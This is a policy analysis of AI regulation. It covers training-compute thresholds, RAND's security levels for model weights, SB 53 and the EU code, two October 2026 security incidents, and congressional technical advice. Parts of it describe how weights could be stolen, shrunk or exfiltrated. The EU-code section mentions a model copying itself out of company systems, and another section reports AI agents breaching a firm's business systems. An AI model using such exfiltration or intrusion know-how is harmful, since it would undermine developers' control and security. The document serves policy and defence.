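| A company spending $5 billion a year whose best model took 8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
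| OpenAI, with GPT-6 Astra at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The second row shows the kind of company Sacks worries about, and the third shows the kind McCandlish described. A threshold of 10^25 with a spending test covers the third company but not the second. It also addresses most of Sacks's concern about what will happen "eventually". As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross any fixed number of operations, but cheaper computing doesn't push anyone over $1 billion in spending. If the duties in Anthropic's draft apply only above a similar size, Sacks is mainly objecting to a label. If they apply to everyone above 10^25, he is right that they would reach some start-ups.

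Neither side has shown that a threshold of 10^25 operations is low enough. Magic says its model matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, and used around half as much as GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, so these figures put Magic's model at about 1.5 × 10^23, far below the proposed threshold, and V4 Pro's pre-training at roughly 8 × 10^24, just under it.

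### What a well-informed aide could have known

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish published a fact that undermined the conclusions that 10^26 covered the frontier comfortably and that 10^25 was excessive. Both conclusions had been sensible given the public evidence four days earlier, when Sacks spoke. An aide who read all of that evidence would have found an estimate near 10^27 for the leading model and a database that lacked many of the newest models.

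Better teaching could not have helped the aide, who might have correctly answered all five questions suggested earlier. Anthropic knew its own totals throughout. It had been recommending 10^25 since June, so lawmakers heard the proposal for about six months without the strongest evidence for it. Sacks also lacked that evidence, and his comparison with 10^27 was a fair use of the public record.

Developers keep these totals secret because competitors could use them to learn how efficient a developer's methods are. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that they should publish the training compute of every model anyway. She points out that Sam Altman says OpenAI wants to be "extremely transparent" and that Amodei has written that "the public deserves to know what is going on". The companies already have these numbers and could release them at once, whereas safety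 reporting takes time to set up.

A law could require developers to give the totals to a regulator in confidence rather than publish them, which would protect most of what they want to keep from competitors. The requirement would have to include models below the threshold. Executive Order 14110 required reports only on models above 10^26, so even if it had stayed in force, it would not have revealed that capable models were appearing below that line.

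Some companies have begun to share a different measurement, pre-training loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses for models going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and wait at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer published that company's loss curve on the same day as McCandlish's disclosure (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

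Loss has one clear advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms and cleaner data. A model that matches another's loss with a tenth of the operations is rated as its equal. But loss describes the model before reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent improvement, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing limits on it. Like the results of capability evaluations, loss is also measured too late for developers to know before training whether a law covers them.

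For now, a legislator can learn more by asking a company at a hearing how many operations it used to train each of its five most capable models, and what it included in the count.

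## Model weight security: what it involves and how rules describe it

A compute threshold decides which developers have duties under a law. In California and the EU, one of those duties concerns the security of model weights, but it has no numerical standard. A legislator can ask a company whether a model took more than 10^26 operations to train and expect a yes or no. But whether the weights are secure depends on who might try to steal them, which copy they might target, and how hard they would try.

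### Why weights get special treatment

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies.

Weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the model's layers, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

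Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can remember an architecture, and many staff need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. The weights, by contrast, are a very large file that few people need to read directly.

How large depends on the number of weights and how much space each one takes up. For a model with one trillion weights, stored as two-byte numbers:

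10^12 weights × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes = 2 terabytes

All the weights count toward the file's size, including those a "mixture of experts" model doesn't use for a given token, because a thief needs every one of them. A pocket-sized portable drive can hold two terabytes. Copying a file that size over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying it would take about six months, which would give a security team much longer to notice.

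RAND recommends limits of this kind, but its experts disagreed. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate users. Others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use, since the answers customers pay for are also outgoing data. A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. The same model then takes up 500 gigabytes.

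Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can get the copies back. RAND counted at least one permanent leak of a leading model, and perhaps two. The models came from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in early 2024. Both companies had given weights to outsiders and someone passed them on, so neither leak required breaking into the developer's computers.

### RAND's five security levels

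RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Attackers can exploit flaws in software, steal passwords, defeat the login system, or bypass it by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. They can also attack through the model, eavesdrop on isolated networks, enter a building, compromise a supplier, or bribe or threaten an employee. Strong defences against one category don't protect against another, so a bribed employee can still steal the weights from a company with excellent software security.

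The five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describe how capable an attacker a developer can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Ordinary commercial security products, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, outside reviews |
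| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access for fewer people, through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

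SL3 is the first level that requires protection against insiders. A company at SL2 may therefore be well protected against most hackers and still have no reliable defence against its own staff.

RAND calls its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and suggested that the missing measures might take about five years to develop. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview of the field, a group called the SL5 Task Force has since been building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard companies can adopt.

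It is difficult to find out how secure the leading developers are. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated the levels publicly. If she is right, the companies were just reaching the level where a developer can expect to stop a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee, and were far from being able to stop a determined state. A legislator who wants a firmer answer for 2026 would have to get it from the companies or from someone who has inspected them.

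### Why the question has no yes-or-no answer

A company at SL3 could truthfully tell one committee that its weights are secure, if it means against criminals, and another that they aren't, if it means against a foreign intelligence agency.

The levels also describe what a defence will probably stop, so an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, to use an invented figure, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Twenty attempts is realistic, because RAND's description of SL4 attackers includes countries that can run more than 100 such operations a year.

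The least protected copy of a model's weights determines how hard they are to steal. A developer may keep copies on the cluster where it trains the model, on researchers' systems, on servers for its own staff, on servers that handle public requests, and on the premises of a customer who runs the model independently.

A legislator will learn more by asking which attackers the protections are meant to stop, which copies of the weights they cover, and who outside the company has tested them. A company can answer these questions without revealing anything that would help a thief.

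### Theft, release, distillation and misuse

Short explanations of AI risk often use the same phrase, such as a model "getting into the wrong hands", for four different events. Weight security does little or nothing to prevent three of them.

Theft is the event that RAND's levels grade. The developer loses control of the model for good, and might not know it.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies. Only a rule about whether and when to publish can make a difference, and a law requiring stronger security doesn't govern that decision. This matters when comparing countries, because *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes most of the known frontier Chinese models as fully open-weight.

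In distillation, a customer trains another model on a hosted model's answers, without copying the weights. Guards and encryption do not prevent this because the customer gets the answers through normal use of the service. The developer can limit each account's queries, look for suspicious patterns of use and ban distillation in its terms of service.

RAND's report covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights and lists distillation among the methods of attack. This broad scope suits a security team, which has to worry about every way of losing the model's abilities. But it confuses legislators, because a headline about a rival "stealing" a model may refer to millions of ordinary questions and answers rather than theft of the weights.

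A user who tricks a hosted chatbot into helping with a crime does not get the model's weights. The developer still controls the model and can respond, which is not the case after a theft or an open release. RAND's report does not cover this kind of misuse, so a company could reach SL5 and still run a chatbot that users can trick into helping them.

### What the rules name

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires the framework to cover, among other subjects, how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The clause lets the developer choose the protections and doesn't specify how capable those parties might be, so a company could comply by describing SL1 practices and following them.

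"Unreleased" is easy to misread. The clause covers a model's weights even when millions of people use the model through an app, because the company has released the model in the everyday sense but has not released its weights.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, these include unauthorised access to or removal of a frontier model's weights, but only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovers someone copied its best model last month therefore has no duty to report the theft as a critical safety incident if nobody has yet been hurt.

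The EU's rules are much more detailed. The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains what that could mean for general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign must write down a "Security Goal" naming the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. A company therefore has to consider hostile states only if it expects them to attack.

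The code then lists measures, including a register of every device that stores weights, strong encryption, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and background checks on staff with access. It also treats the model as a possible insider threat and calls for barriers to stop it from copying itself out of the company's systems. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must then explain its choices in a report to the EU's AI Office, including how far they align with international standards or guidance "such as the RAND Securing AI Model Weights report".

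The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. As open-weight models improve, more closed models become exempt. A separate safety commitment covers misuse of hosted models, through filters and training models to refuse. It also covers open release, since one of the measures it gives as an example is withholding the weights at first.

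The US government briefly tried to control where weights could go. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to many countries. Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open one, for much the same reason as in the EU. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier, and neither objection concerned the rule's technical description of weights.

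In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

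| Rule | Security standard | Attacker | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, clause on weights | None | "Internal or external parties" | Theft |
| EU code, security commitment | A list of measures, with RAND's report as an example of guidance | Insiders, non-state outsiders and others the company expects | Theft, and distillation slightly, by limiting output |
| EU code, safety commitment | None for weights | Users who try to get past safeguards | Open release and hosted misuse |
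| US export rule, withdrawn | Conditions for some data centres abroad | None; it named destinations | A company's own transfers abroad |
| China's draft | None reported | None reported | Overseas deployment and some open-source exports |

The two export rules mainly govern a company deliberately sending its own weights to another country, which is not one of the four events. They could make theft harder by keeping weights out of badly protected places, but a licence requirement doesn't itself stop a thief. The Chinese draft doesn't restrict distillation because it doesn't cover access through an API.

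### Vague by mistake or on purpose

Only the EU code requires a company to say which attackers it is defending against, and it lets the company choose them. The code cites RAND's scale, so its drafters knew of the five defined levels, but they chose not to require any of them.

They had respectable reasons. Models differ in how dangerous they would be if stolen, and the code lets companies strengthen protection in stages as models become more capable. The experts RAND consulted couldn't agree on what SL4 and SL5 should contain, and RAND expected its advice on AI-specific defences to change rapidly. General cybersecurity frameworks, including the main American one, have also moved away from fixed levels so that each organisation can set its own requirements. RAND accepts this for companies that risk only their own money, but warns that when a theft could harm the public, companies that set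 their own requirements may reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes.

Industry also wanted flexibility. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, includes a request for "more outcome-oriented and less prescriptive Measures" throughout the code. The final code's permission to substitute one measure for another is consistent with that request, but the request wasn't specific to security, so it doesn't show that lobbying shaped the security commitment.

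California had different reasons. According to the findings in *California SB 53* (2025), the law is meant to increase transparency, and safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". A California State Senate press release describes the bill as writing companies' voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field. A drafter with that aim has no reason to require a level of security that the companies have not promised.

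A drawback of this approach is that the more precisely a company describes its security, the more it is bound to do. SB 53 makes a developer follow its own framework, so a company that writes "industry-leading protections" takes on almost no duty.

The need for secrecy explains some of the vagueness, though less than companies may suggest. A public list of a developer's defences would help attackers plan, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 lets developers redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. But a developer reveals very little by naming the class of attacker it can stop. If a company announced that it could stop criminal groups but not a top-priority operation by a major state, foreign intelligence agencies would learn nothing they couldn't have read in RAND's 2024 report. The announcement might be news to customers and investors,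 which gives the company a commercial reason not to make it.

The Californian clause shows less sign of misunderstanding. It covers tampering as well as copying, and insiders as well as outsiders, and it excludes published weights. Someone who thought weight security meant keeping hackers off a website would probably have missed all three.

The injury condition in the incident definition is a better candidate. A drafter who knows that nobody can recall stolen weights should want to hear about a theft before anyone uses them. But SB 53 attaches a similar condition to a model's loss of control, so the drafters may simply have wanted to limit reporting to serious harm. Some legislators who voted for the bill may believe that it requires companies to keep their weights secure. A briefing could correct that in one sentence by explaining that the law requires companies to describe their security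 practices and then follow them.

A clearer clause could require a developer to state publicly which class of attacker its protections should stop and who tested them, and to give a regulator the details in confidence. It would not need to copy RAND's lists. The EU code already includes the second requirement, since companies must give the AI Office an unredacted report except where national security law requires redactions.

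### The October 2026 incidents

Two incidents in one month tested how well the public could interpret a statement about weights.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and prosecutors accused the engineer of planting the device to record conversations, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had "no indications" so far of the engineer "inappropriately accessing or exfiltrating" its model weights, source code or customer data.

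That statement is narrower than "nothing was stolen". It covers only one person, and "inappropriately" allows for access the engineer needed for work. "No indications" describes what OpenAI had found so far, so its value depends on how thoroughly the company records access to its weights. RAND expects a company to log every sensitive interaction from SL2 upwards, but it also notes that most intrusions by the most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

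More importantly, it doesn't mention conversations, which are what a recorder captures. An engineer can't recite two terabytes of model weights in a meeting, but can explain a new training method in a few minutes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to secrets of this kind and reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who learns such a method gets the same reduction in compute.

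Methods are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore give methods a separate five-level scale, and a company could reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on methods. OpenAI's statement, even if accurate, concerns the security of weights, while the recorder threatened the security of methods. It isn't known what the device picked up. Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026) reports that its contents were encrypted, and the criminal complaint doesn't specify what the engineer might have wanted to do with any recordings.

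Later that month, a start-up called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral, founded by former members of the US government's DOGE office, sells AI security tools, so it benefits when people worry about break-ins. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) summarizes the Washington Post's reporting on the incident. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent several days trying to break Anthropic's own software and failed. It then got in through commercial software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. The agents reached meeting records, salary details and internal chat messages about advanced models.

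Anthropic said Cathedral had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems but had not touched model weights, the code of its AI systems, or customers' conversations with its models. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

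The headlines gave readers different impressions of what was breached. The Chinese headline refers to Anthropic's "internal systems", which could include the servers that hold the weights. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) uses the more accurate "business systems".

If Anthropic's account is right, the intruders in its sales software had not reached the weights when the company cut them off, which is mildly good news about how it separates its systems. The incident doesn't show that the weights would be safe from someone trying to steal them, because Cathedral was looking for flaws to report and says it held back. A thief could have stayed quiet and used the salary details and internal messages to choose an employee to bribe or impersonate. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's findings for the Post, thought the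 problems it found were significant. He said outside software is a difficult risk for every company, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

Neither company said which attackers its protections are meant to stop. Both statements would have been more useful if the companies had also said which logs they checked, how far back they looked, and whether anyone outside the company had confirmed the result.

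## Technical advice inside legislatures

A committee that wants to question a company's statement about its model weights needs an adviser who can spot what the statement leaves out and who doesn't work for the company. The US Congress employed such advisers in its Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, and most proposals for improving the technical advice Congress receives use that office as their starting point.

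### The Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1960s, the congressional committees that oversaw federal research spending got their expert advice from the agencies that would spend the money. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) quotes Representative Charles Mosher's complaint that Congress was "outmanned and outgunned". Mosher and a Democratic colleague spent years building support for advisers who worked only for Congress, and in 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

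Twelve legislators, half from each party, governed the office. Committees requested studies, staff carried them out, and panels of outside experts reviewed them. According to AIP, the office had about 150 staff and a budget of $22 million a year by the end, and released around 50 reports a year at its height. If its budget was about the same in its busiest years, each report cost roughly $440,000. CSRL (2026) puts the total at about 750 reports, averaging 100 to 300 pages each.

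Erica Goldman's archival research for the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) found that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took most of a decade to earn both parties' trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit. The board then gave up its role in hiring staff and choosing expert panels. In 1984, the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused.

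Goldman judges the office by three qualities that scholars of science policy consider necessary for advice to influence decisions. The advice must be credible, legitimate in the eyes of opposing sides, and salient, meaning useful for a decision someone is about to make. Improving one quality usually weakens another. Goldman thinks OTA was credible and legitimate but never salient, and that it closed because too few members used it. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, instead blames Speaker Newt Gingrich and a conservative movement that resented the office. Both may be right, since a party looking for savings can most easily cut an office that few members would miss.

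### Who advises Congress now

The nearest replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The team started in 2019 with 49 staff and now has more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that it is "better than nothing" but doesn't fully replace OTA.

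GAO's published work can be slow. It convened 12 experts on AI and privacy in January 2025 and issued two recommendations in March 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026). Training compute that grows fourfold a year would increase about fivefold in those 14 months. Private briefings can come much sooner. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) describes how the GAO team briefed committees during the debate on the CHIPS Act, a $280 billion law to support American chipmaking and research, and published its report later.

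Fellowships put specialists in legislative offices. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress, and the Horizon Fellowship places experts in Congress and federal agencies. Booth, for example, joined the Senate Banking Committee's staff through a fellowship and left to become a professor. A fellow can answer a question the same afternoon, but the office loses that expertise when the fellow leaves.

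Critics object that fellowships too often have links to the technology industry. These links don't prove that a fellow's advice is biased, but an office that took on a fellow because nobody else there understood AI would struggle to tell. Kosar thinks the fellowships are broadly positive but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for "brain power" it could hire itself.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) trains existing staff instead. Its *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) describes the first such event, which brought 25 congressional staff from both parties to campus for three days. By comparison, members' offices in the House alone employ more than 6,000 people. The sessions ranged from deepfakes to health care and competition with China, so foundation models were one topic among many. The account summarises the speakers' remarks but includes no test of what the staff learned.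 ChatGPT came out three months later, so anyone who attended only that year soon needed updated training.

Company briefings cost Congress nothing, and companies know things nobody else does, such as how much compute their models took. Samuel Hammond, who trains congressional staff, points out that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts and an obvious commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. Some companies also offer draft bills. *I Want My OTA* describes one that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An aide who receives that text needs to ask who would measure the risk before the model's release, and how.

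| Source of advice | Independence from AI companies | Speed | Cost to Congress | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | High | Some quick answers, but mostly known for long reports | $22 million a year at its end, or $45 million today | Reputation |
| GAO's science team | High | Quick briefings, slower reports | Part of a budget of about $812 million | A claimed role in the CHIPS Act |
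| Fellowships | Depends on the funder | Immediate | Low | Fellows' own accounts |
| Stanford's boot camp | University-run | Once a year | A few days of staff time | None reported |
| Company briefings | None | Fast | None | Changes to bills that companies requested |

The effect of company advice is the easiest to trace because companies request specific wording, as Anthropic did for SB 1047, and anyone can compare the request with the next draft. Reports from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) set out options without recommending one, so it is much harder to show that any of them changed a law.

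### What the companies spend

Companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Transformer gives the figures for 2025, and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, gives those for the first half of 2026. For the third quarter, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports Meta's spending, and POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a combined figure for three other companies.

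| Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Meta $26 million; Google $16.5 million; OpenAI and Anthropic together $6 million |
| January to June 2026 | Google about $6.5 million; Microsoft about $5 million; Anthropic $3.53 million; OpenAI $2.22 million |
| July to September 2026 | Meta $5.9 million; OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together about $7.5 million |

The four companies in the first row spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, slightly more than OTA's final budget in today's money. The comparison is rough, because Meta and Google also lobby on subjects such as antitrust and children's safety, and the disclosures don't show how much they spent explaining AI. A company's total also doesn't show which rules it wants. Anthropic, for example, outspent OpenAI in the first half of 2026 and favours a compute threshold that would cover more of its own models.

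Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. A better explanation of FLOP won't reassure a member who is worried about facing one of those groups at the next election.

### Advice in other legislatures

Germany's parliament kept its own technology assessment office and published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch. That is fast for a parliamentary study, though we can't tell from the speed how many members read it.

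The UK Parliament has had an Office of Science and Technology, known for its short briefing notes, since 1989. The office had existed for 35 years when García Martínez began meeting parliamentarians who were only somewhat familiar with AI, so having such an office doesn't guarantee that members learn from it. Britain has stronger technical expertise in government. The AI Security Institute can pay above normal civil service limits to attract specialists, and another programme brings people from industry into the public sector for a year. Kosar notes that civil servants do more of the policy work in parliamentary systems, so expertise in government has more influence on policy there than it would in Washington. But an opposition MP who relies on the government's experts to assess the government's bill has the same problem Mosher had in the 1960s.

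The European Parliament also has a technology assessment panel, made up of its own members. The scientific panel under the AI Act instead advises the officials who apply the law.

### The case for rebuilding OTA

On 29 October 2026, five members of the House introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. One sponsor, Representative Sean Casten, gave a good reason for it in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). He feels able to judge energy technologies but claims no such expertise in cybersecurity. Every member, even one with a technical degree, is a layperson on most subjects.

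Kosar wants a broker who can help legislators "understand what they're not being told". Moran adds that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or more than 350 lobbyists. In the Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, Zach Graves and Daniel Schuman consider expanding GAO's team or reviving OTA, and prefer doing both so that each can specialise. Slow, thorough studies and quick answers to aides' questions probably do need different teams.

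Cost is a weak objection to a new office, though it is the most common one. Graves thinks an equivalent of OTA would now need closer to $100 million a year, which Kosar calls a rounding error in federal spending. The main danger is that the office will be too small to do its job. The new bill specifies no funding, and Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the most recent request was for $6 million. At OTA's final cost per employee, about $300,000 in today's money, that would pay for 20 people to cover AI, biotechnology, fusion energy and every other technical subject.

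The bill addresses the complaint about slowness by requiring replies within two weeks. That is plenty of time to explain what 10^26 operations cost or which models exceed that number, but too little for opposing experts to review a new proposal properly. The office could therefore gain salience but lose credibility, as Goldman's criteria predict.

The objection about capture is more serious. The office's staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year. An engineer from an AI company could advise on rules for that company and then return to it. Congress could reduce the risk by having permanent staff review the advice and by publishing each adviser's employer. Putting people who disagree on the same panel, as OTA did, also helps.

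### Lack of knowledge or lack of will

Another objection is that Congress could already have better advice if it wanted to. The Brennan Center attributes the long decline in congressional and support-agency staff mainly to cuts Congress made to its own budget. Kosar says members could fund these agencies at any level they like, but few will argue for more funding because voters assume Congress already has too many staff.

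In June 2025, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a bill that would have cut GAO's budget to $415.4 million, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriations Panel Seeks To Slash GAO funding*. The National Taxpayers Union's *Cutting Congress’s Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake* puts the previous year's budget at $812 million. GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned that the cut would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs and reverse Congress's instruction to build up scientific expertise, MeriTalk reported. The cut didn't become law. GAO later asked for $860 million for 2027, which it described as a 5.9% increase, so its 2026 budget must have been about $812 million again. Even with the increase, it expected to have 10.2% fewer staff than in late 2024.

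This is good evidence that many members don't value independent advice enough to pay for it. But Dodaro also wrote in his letter that 95% of GAO's work comes from legal mandates or requests from Congress, so members do use the advice they have. The Belfer Center finds that members look for technical information when constituents press them, when a committee takes up the subject, or after a disaster. Incidents like the Hugging Face hack may therefore create more demand for advice than any argument for a new office.

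Members can also seem unwilling to act when they don't know there is a problem. For example, a member who doesn't know that a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the dangerous models each year has no reason to ask for help updating it.

### Does better advice produce better rules?

California offers the best test because the experts' advice and the law are both public. Governor Newsom requested the advice in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared as a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and was completed in June. SB 53's sponsors amended the bill three weeks later.

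| Advice | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Don't use training compute alone | Compute alone decides which models count as frontier models |
| Avoid general tests of a developer's size | Heavier duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Make it possible to change the measure as well as the number | An agency recommends changes each year and the legislature decides |
| Define reportable incidents narrowly at first | Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury |
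| Encourage assessment by third parties | No required audits |

The experts' influence is clearest in the law's updating procedure, where the criteria for a good definition closely follow theirs. The law departs from their advice on who should be covered. They had warned that a test of company size could miss small developers with powerful models, such as DeepSeek, and catch large firms in other industries that were only trying out AI. But they had also said that a threshold should match its purpose, and that a revenue test may be appropriate for protecting start-ups, so legislators with that aim could find support for such a test in the same report.

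SB 53's incident reporting rules match expert advice. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms because too many reports could hide the important ones. They also wanted agencies to review the definition often and widen it if needed. The Hugging Face hack later fell outside the rules, which makes the result look worse in hindsight. The requirement that someone be hurt may therefore come from sensible advice that the legislature adopted without a quick way to revise it, rather than from a misunderstanding about stolen weights.

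One warning was that if companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may decide that it doesn't, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. The warning had no visible effect on SB 53, which still relies on each developer to calculate its own training compute.

Well-informed people have also chosen rough thresholds. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and is a sponsor of the bill to rebuild OTA, is a lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations that officials can raise but not lower. The EU had a parliamentary technology panel and the Commission's own specialists, and still chose 10^25 without explaining why. Bommasani and colleagues listed the faults of training compute but concluded that it may still be the most attractive measure of its kind and could work as an initial filter. A crude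 threshold is therefore poor evidence that the drafters lacked technical advice, since good advisers might recommend one.

The claimed success of GAO's team shows how hard it is to prove that technical advice influenced a law. The team gave Congress more than 70 policy options for the chip shortage, and Congress passed a large law on chips. With so many options, some were likely to match the law even if nobody had read them. Showing influence would require finding a provision that appeared only after the team suggested it and that no lobbyist or agency had already proposed.

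Comparing legislatures can't easily show whether technical advice improves laws, because those that pay for more advice also tend to have longer sessions and more staff, and may care more about the subject. Any of these could explain a better law. Comparing Congress before and after it closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 is also difficult, because the closure came soon after the House changed party control and during a broader round of spending cuts. The trial by Crowley and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning offices at random, but it counted bills that referred to research and didn't measure whether they were better.

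A new congressional office could run a similar trial cheaply. With 20 staff, it would receive more requests than it could answer, so it could choose at random which of the less urgent ones to take, then compare the resulting bills from offices it helped with those from offices it didn't. Reviewers who didn't know which offices had received help could check the bills for specific faults, such as setting a compute threshold without providing a way to lower it.

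### Teach legislators or let an agency decide

Legislators could also leave the technical definition to an agency. They would require developers of the most dangerous models to protect their weights and report incidents, and the agency's specialists would decide which models qualify. But voters can't remove an agency engineer who chooses a bad threshold, as they can a legislator. Fewer people notice a change in an agency's rules than a vote on a bill, and the affected companies are among the most likely to notice.

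An agency can also fail to act. The Institute for Law & AI drafted a model clause under which an AI law would take effect only once the Secretary of Commerce found that software could check compliance cheaply and accurately. The institute acknowledges that nothing in the clause forces the Secretary to make that finding, so an administration that dislikes regulation could delay the law much longer than legislators intended. Similarly, the Commerce Department never finished the rules that could have replaced the temporary threshold in Executive Order 14110.

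Vague delegation to agencies became riskier in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the doctrine under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress can still explicitly authorize an agency to set a number, but it can't count on judges to accept the agency's reading where the law is unclear. The Brennan Center argues that Congress therefore has to legislate in greater detail and lacks the support to do so.

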